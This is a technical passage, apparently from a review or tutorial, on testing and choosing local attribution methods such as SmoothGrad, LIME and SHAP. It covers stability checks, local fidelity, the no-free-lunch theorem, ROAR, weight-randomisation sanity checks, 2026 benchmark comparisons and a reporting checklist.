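In the first experiment, Han and colleagues checked that the framework reproduces the results of existing software. They predicted life expectancy from World Health Organization (WHO) data with 2,938 rows and 20 features. They also used HELOC data on 9,871 home equity credit applications, with 24 features, to predict whether applicants would avoid falling 90 days behind on payments. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks. They then explained 100 predictions with seven methods, once with Captum and once by fitting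 the corresponding surrogate to 1,000 perturbed copies of the input.

Each method's two versions gave very similar explanations. This mainly confirms that the code matches the algebra, because most of the table's entries are true by definition. SmoothGrad's explanations resembled the local gradient, while those from LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input resembled one another.

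This grouping probably depends on the models being close to linear. On the WHO data, the networks' squared error on test rows was only about 16% lower than linear regression's, and on HELOC their accuracy was 75%, compared with 74% for logistic regression. All the mask methods agree on a linear model, so we can learn little from these data about how far they diverge when interactions are strong. In the running example, narrow LIME gives x₂ three times as much attribution as SHAP does. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

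The second experiment tested what Han and colleagues call model recovery. If the black-box model is linear, a method passes when some setting of its noise makes the surrogate identical to the model. Only the noise methods passed on the WHO regression, and a logistic regression on the HELOC data gave similar results. Han and colleagues therefore recommend noise methods for continuous features and mask methods for binary ones. For features with several discrete values, they suggest designing a new method.

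Model recovery is a useful check, but on linear models it mostly tests which units the attributions are in. Han and colleagues say the mask methods fail to recover a linear model because the surrogate's input is the mask instead of the altered features. With the altered features as input, the mask methods recover the model too. Dividing each attribution by xᵢ − bᵢ, wherever that isn't zero, has the same effect. The failure is therefore a reason to prefer noise methods only for someone who wants slopes.

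Their more basic objection is that LIME, as proposed, doesn't approximate the model in the original input space. Function approximation requires both functions to accept the same inputs, but LIME's surrogate accepts only ones and zeros. On continuous data, LIME and KernelSHAP therefore fit the framework in form only. Their surrogates can't make a prediction for x₁ = 1.5, and treating the coefficients as slopes can produce large errors. In the running example, using SHAP's 2.97 for x₁ as a slope would predict that raising x₁ from 1 to 1.5 adds 1.49 to the output. The true increase is 3.49, and SmoothGrad's slope of 7 predicts 3.50.

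Han and colleagues also prove that no single explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood, so SmoothGrad can predict this step well and still fail when several features are removed. Setting x₁, x₂ and x₃ to 0 together lowers the output by 6.97, which matches the sum of the SHAP values, while SmoothGrad times input predicts a drop of 19. The objection to masks is also much weaker for text, because a word is either present or absent and the masks cover every deletion a user could ask about.

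## Testing an explanation and choosing a method

Three checks, done in order, show how far a user can trust an explanation. The first is whether repeated runs give similar results, because large random differences between runs can hide the effect of a new noise level. The second is whether the explanation changes when the noise level does. The third is a measure of fit, which means little while the explanation is still changing.

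1. Repeat the explanation with new random seeds, and raise the number of copies until the ranking settles.
2. Change the setting that controls the neighbourhood, which is the noise level σ for SmoothGrad, the kernel width ν for LIME and the background data for SHAP. Note where signs or rankings change.
3. Draw fresh copies from the chosen neighbourhood and measure how well the explanation predicts the model's output on them.

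### Repeating the explanation

For the running example, f(x) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₁) + x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 2, 3), SmoothGrad times input with σ = 0.1 and unlimited copies gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ attributions of 7, 6 and 6. With 5 copies, Captum's default, x₁ gets a lower attribution than x₂ in about a quarter of runs. This happens in 2% to 3% of runs with 50 copies and almost never with 500.

The order of x₂ and x₃ never settles because their values have the same limit. If two features keep swapping places while their values draw closer together, it is right to report them as tied.

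Ten runs are enough to estimate the standard deviation of each attribution to within about a quarter of its value. Each run should use new seeds for everything random, including the choice of SHAP's background rows and LIME's image segmentation. Runs must agree for an explanation to be reliable, but their agreement alone proves little. GLIME's explanations agreed almost perfectly across seeds at a width where nearly every sampled copy was identical to the input.

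### Sampling error or a different question

Using more copies reduces the difference between two runs at the same setting, but not a difference caused by the setting itself. The table shows the first SmoothGrad slope of the running example, which approaches 9.93 at σ = 0.02 and 7.00 at σ = 0.1 as the number of copies grows.

| Comparison | Gap with 50 copies | Gap with 5,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
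| Two runs at σ = 0.1 | typically 0.71 | typically 0.07 |
| A run at σ = 0.02 and a run at σ = 0.1 | 2.93, give or take 0.60 | 2.93, give or take 0.06 |

The gap of 2.93 is real and is the part of the ripple's slope that remains at the smaller noise level. Neither slope is more correct than the other.

The same comparison works in practice, where the limits are unknown. With four times as many copies, a gap due to sampling roughly halves, while a gap due to the setting does not change. A persistent gap can also come from a software default, such as KernelSHAP's cap of ten features, so it helps to rule those out first. With a narrow LIME kernel, more copies help in principle, but the number needed can be impractically large. OptiLIME manages this trade-off between fit and stability.

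Sarpong and Commey propose a similar routine for disagreements between two methods. The analyst confirms that both methods explain the same output over the same features, compares their baselines and how they remove features, and measures each method's error against a run with a larger budget. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks. By that standard, a difference between a plain gradient and KernelSHAP needs no investigation, since the two compute different quantities.

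A reasonable way to start varying the neighbourhood is to halve and double its setting. The useful result is the range of settings over which the signs and the leading features stay the same. In the running example, changing the baseline reverses the sign of SHAP's attribution for x₂, so a claim that x₂ "raised the prediction" has to name the baseline.

### Measuring local fidelity on fresh copies

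Local fidelity is how well an explanation predicts the model's output on altered copies of the input from a stated neighbourhood. It must be measured on copies that were not used to fit the surrogate, because a surrogate can fit a small sample closely by chance. Han and colleagues recommend splitting the copies into training, validation and test sets, as in other machine-learning tasks, and they know of no LIME implementation that does so.

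The table compares three sets of slopes by R², the share of the variation in the running example's output that each set reproduces on fresh noisy copies. Each set is used in a linear function whose intercept is the average output for those copies.

| Slopes | Tested at σ = 0.02 | Tested at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Local gradient (11.82, 3, 2) | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| SmoothGrad at σ = 0.02 (9.93, 3, 2) | 0.98 | 0.85 |
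| SmoothGrad at σ = 0.1 (7, 3, 2) | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Each SmoothGrad explanation does best in the neighbourhood it came from, so a fidelity score without its neighbourhood says very little.

A low score can also mean that no linear function fits well. With a very wide kernel, LIME's coefficients for the running example, (2.47, 1.5, 1.5), account for 54% of the variation over the eight masks. No linear function can do better, because the product term isn't linear, so more copies won't raise the score. The user can shrink the neighbourhood, or report that the features interact and that single-feature numbers describe the interaction poorly.

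The right test for a SHAP value is how close it comes to the exact Shapley value, not its fidelity. Shapley values divide up a difference in output among the features. Even the exact values, with their intercept of 0, predict worse than a constant would on the same eight masks (R² = −0.53).

All three checks miss an attack described by Sarpong and Commey, in which a model discriminates on real cases but behaves harmlessly on the unrealistic copies that LIME and KernelSHAP make. Fresh copies from the same neighbourhood look just as unrealistic, so the fidelity score stays high. Comparing the explanation's predictions with the model's outputs on real rows close to the input is more likely to reveal the attack.

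### The no free lunch theorem

Han and colleagues prove that if a model is far from linear, an explanation that fits it well in one neighbourhood must fit it badly in some other neighbourhood. Let G be the set of allowed surrogates for the model f, such as all linear functions. Each surrogate has a largest error over the whole input space, and d(f, G) is the smallest of these largest errors. For any explanation of f at x, there is a neighbourhood of x in which the explanation's largest error is at least d(f, G).

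The proof uses the straight line from x to the input where the explanation's error is largest as the new neighbourhood. The largest error on this line is therefore the explanation's largest error anywhere, which is at least d(f, G) because no surrogate's largest error is below d(f, G).

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It concerns the error at the worst point in a neighbourhood, whereas most fidelity scores average the error over the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood where the explanation fails may also extend far from x and include inputs of no practical interest. If the model is linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem's bound is trivial. The bound is also weak for a nearly linear model. For example, the line y = x stays within 0.1 of x + 0.1 sin(50x), so the theorem guarantees only that the squared error reaches 0.01 somewhere.

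Han and colleagues conclude that once the user fixes the neighbourhood and the measure of error, the best explanation is the one that minimises that error there. The theorem rules out a best explanation only when no neighbourhood is specified, so it does not show that all methods are equally good.

### The test's perturbations can pick the winner

Han and colleagues' third experiment shows the same dependence in a common kind of test. They explained 100 predictions with each method, ranked the features, and altered either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked ones. In one version they set these features to zero, and in the other they added Gaussian noise. If a ranking is good, altering the top features should change the output a lot and altering the bottom ones should change it little.

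LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best when the test replaced features with zeros, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when it added noise. This held across both datasets and their models.

Even a linear model can produce this reversal. In the earlier example of an investor's capital, x₂ has the steeper slope but x₁ contributes more to the total. Methods that measure contributions therefore score better on a removal test, and methods that measure slopes score better on a noise test, although both describe the model perfectly.

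A widely used score called infidelity makes the dependence exact. For an attribution φ and a random change I to the input, it is

E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

the average squared error when φ predicts how much the output changes. Sarpong and Commey give the attribution that minimises it, which is a least-squares solution that depends on the distribution of I. If I is independent Gaussian noise at level σ, this solution is the common limit of SmoothGrad and C-LIME at the same σ. A benchmark that scores methods this way has chosen its winner before any model runs, apart from sampling error.

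### Removing pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to remove one source of bias from deletion tests. A network wasn't trained on images with most of their pixels blanked out, so its accuracy may collapse because the images are unfamiliar, whichever pixels are missing. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53%.

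The remove-and-retrain (ROAR) test ranks the pixels of every training and test image by attribution, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the mean colour, and trains five new networks on each altered dataset. If the highest-ranked pixels are the informative ones, accuracy should drop sharply. The experiments used ImageNet and datasets of food and bird photographs.

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradient values during the backward pass) did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad with 15 copies did no better either, and was often worse than a single gradient. But SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random on all three datasets.

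The two successful variants are closely related because the mean of the squared gradients equals their variance plus the square of their mean. They give nearly the same map when the average gradient is small, as it appeared to be for many of the images Hooker and colleagues used. Squaring a single gradient map, without averaging, made it perform slightly better than random. Squaring can change the order of the values in a map only if some are negative, so SmoothGrad probably did poorly in part because it ranked pixels with strongly negative gradients as the least important.

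Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the one the method explained. The new network can also learn from pixels that the original didn't use, so accuracy may not fall until every pixel carrying the same information is removed. ROAR is therefore better evidence of where the information in a dataset lies than of how one model reached one prediction.

ROAR scores can also improve when an attribution map gains no information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed maps with a Gaussian blur or a filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby, neither of which uses the model. The blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the filter in 74. Under ROAD, a variant designed to correct other flaws of ROAR, the blur improved the score in 78 comparisons and the filter in 76.

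The shape of the removed area explains much of this. Networks retrained on bird photographs with a random half of the pixels removed reached 71% accuracy, but they reached only 28% when the removed half was a single random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so scattered gaps destroy little of it. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels, so some of these two methods' lead may come from the shape of the area they remove.

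The random rectangles are stronger evidence that ROAR is misleading than the blurring result, because they contain no information about the model. The blurring result alone wouldn't prove it, since an estimate can become more accurate without gaining information, as when someone averages noisy measurements. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry each map is alongside its ROAR score, and not ranking methods by that score alone.

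### Randomising the model

A test can alter the model instead of the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the explanations before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the true labels. An explanation that hardly changes can't be describing what the model learned.

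Guided backpropagation's maps barely changed when the model's weights were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. The plain gradient passed both this test and a second one, in which the model was trained on shuffled labels. SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially in the second test.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on whether the attributions kept their signs. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar to the originals after several layers were randomized, and the outline of a bird remained visible. These methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the weights are. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. It is therefore worth comparing signed attributions as well as absolute ones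 when running this check.

Later work gives reasons to trust the test less. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the data and the task. Guided backpropagation also passed when the images combined several objects and only one of them determined the label. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) adds that random weights may not change a model's behaviour enough to change a correct explanation, so a correct explanation can fail the test.

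Sarpong and Commey treat the weight-randomisation test as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. Their table of published results has no entry for LIME or KernelSHAP. Both methods use only the model's outputs, so if randomising the weights changes those outputs, it will nearly always change the attributions too. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for either method.

Another test, developed for text classifiers, has a known answer. The tester plants a telltale word in the training data, confirms that the trained model relies on it, and checks whether the explanation ranks it among the most important words. The test doesn't depend on the tester's choice of noise or masks, but it covers only the kind of shortcut the tester planted.

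### How far practice varied in 2026

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out effects on 32 datasets with three types of model. They grouped the models by predictive performance. The table shows the range of the group averages for cases that every model classified correctly. Faithfulness runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the attributions track the change in output when features are altered. Sensitivity is the average change in the explanation when the input changes slightly.

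| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

Pereira and colleagues say the leave-one-out effects score high on faithfulness because the test alters features in much the same way as the method does. On a different score, computed by removing features in order of importance, the three methods' averages differed by at most about 0.04.

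The other rows may be unreliable because of the settings used. LIME used 200 Gaussian copies and a kernel width of 0.1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each column, and the kernel is exp(−D²/(2ν²)), those 200 copies are equivalent to less than one equally weighted copy, even on the smallest table, which has four columns. The regression then has almost no data to fit, which would explain low faithfulness. It could also explain the low sensitivity, since attributions can't change much once a penalty has shrunk them towards zero.

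KernelSHAP also used 200 samples, although the tables had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. For 93 features, the SHAP package would use 2,234 samples by default. Much of KernelSHAP's apparent sensitivity may therefore be sampling variance, since leave-one-out effects, which involve no random sampling, scored much lower on sensitivity. Explaining the same input twice would have shown how much the explanations differ from sampling alone, and that difference could have been subtracted from the sensitivity score.

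*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, from the same year, worked very differently.

| Setting | Pereira and colleagues | *Uncertainty Gating* |
|---|---|---|
| Columns per table | 4 to 1,776 | 7 to 16 |
| LIME copies | 200 | 5,000 |
| LIME kernel width | 0.1 | package default, 2.0 to 3.0 for these tables |
| KernelSHAP | 200 samples | 100 background rows |
| SmoothGrad | not tested | 20 copies at σ = 0.1 |
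| Measure of stability | size of the change | agreement between rankings |

The two studies tested LIME with very different settings. One used 25 times as many copies as the other for far smaller tables, with a kernel at least 20 times as wide. The studies also use "stability" to mean different things, since a large change in the values can leave a ranking unchanged and a tiny change can reorder it. Neither study's conclusions about LIME or SHAP can be assumed to apply in other settings without a new check.

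### Matching the method to the question

The choice of method follows from what the user wants to know.

| Question | Method | Setting that defines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does the output respond to a small change in a feature? | SmoothGrad, or C-LIME for models without usable gradients | σ, about the size of the change |
| What happens if this one part is removed? | Leave-one-out effect | What replaces the part |
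| What does this part add when others are missing too? | LIME with masks | Inclusion probability q, and what replaces the parts |
| How much of the difference from a reference does each feature account for? | SHAP | The baseline or background data |

Averaging the results of several methods doesn't help a user, because the average of a slope and a share of a difference has no meaning. Running two methods is useful when a user has two questions, such as a loan applicant who wants to know why their score is below average and how a slightly higher income would change it.

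*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) reviews the same three methods and concludes that relying on them may be worse than not using them. One experiment it cites asked people to edit hotel reviews so that a language model became less confident. Explanations from LIME and Integrated Gradients didn't help them do this any better, but a single linear model trained to imitate the language model's predictions did. This result is a good reason to test whether an explanation helps with the task at hand, but it doesn't support a general verdict, because the right explanation for one task can be useless for another.

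### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Applied to SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP, it asks for the following.

- The model, and the exact output explained, such as a class score or a probability.
- What counts as a feature, and whether the displayed values are signed, absolute, clipped or smoothed.
- The baseline, or the background data and the number of rows.
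- The neighbourhood distribution: σ with its units, or the kernel width with its distance and software, or marginal or conditional replacement.
- How the method drew its copies, how many it used, the random seeds and the spread between runs.
- Which properties the attributions have, such as adding up to a difference in output.
- The result of a randomisation check.
- One score for faithfulness and one for stability, with the perturbations behind each.
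- Known problems that apply, such as correlated columns.

The checklist doesn't cover how the result depends on the neighbourhood setting. A study should also report the range of σ, ν or background data over which the signs and the leading features stayed the same.

Someone still has to interpret the numbers after filling in the items. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a SHAP explanation of a credit model's probability of default, with an infidelity of 0.012 under Gaussian noise. That number looks tiny because infidelity is a squared error. Its square root is 0.11, so estimates of the change in default probability based on the attributions would typically be off by 11 percentage points. The example lists no sampling error because the algorithm for tree models is exact, but the 1,000 background rows are themselves a sample.
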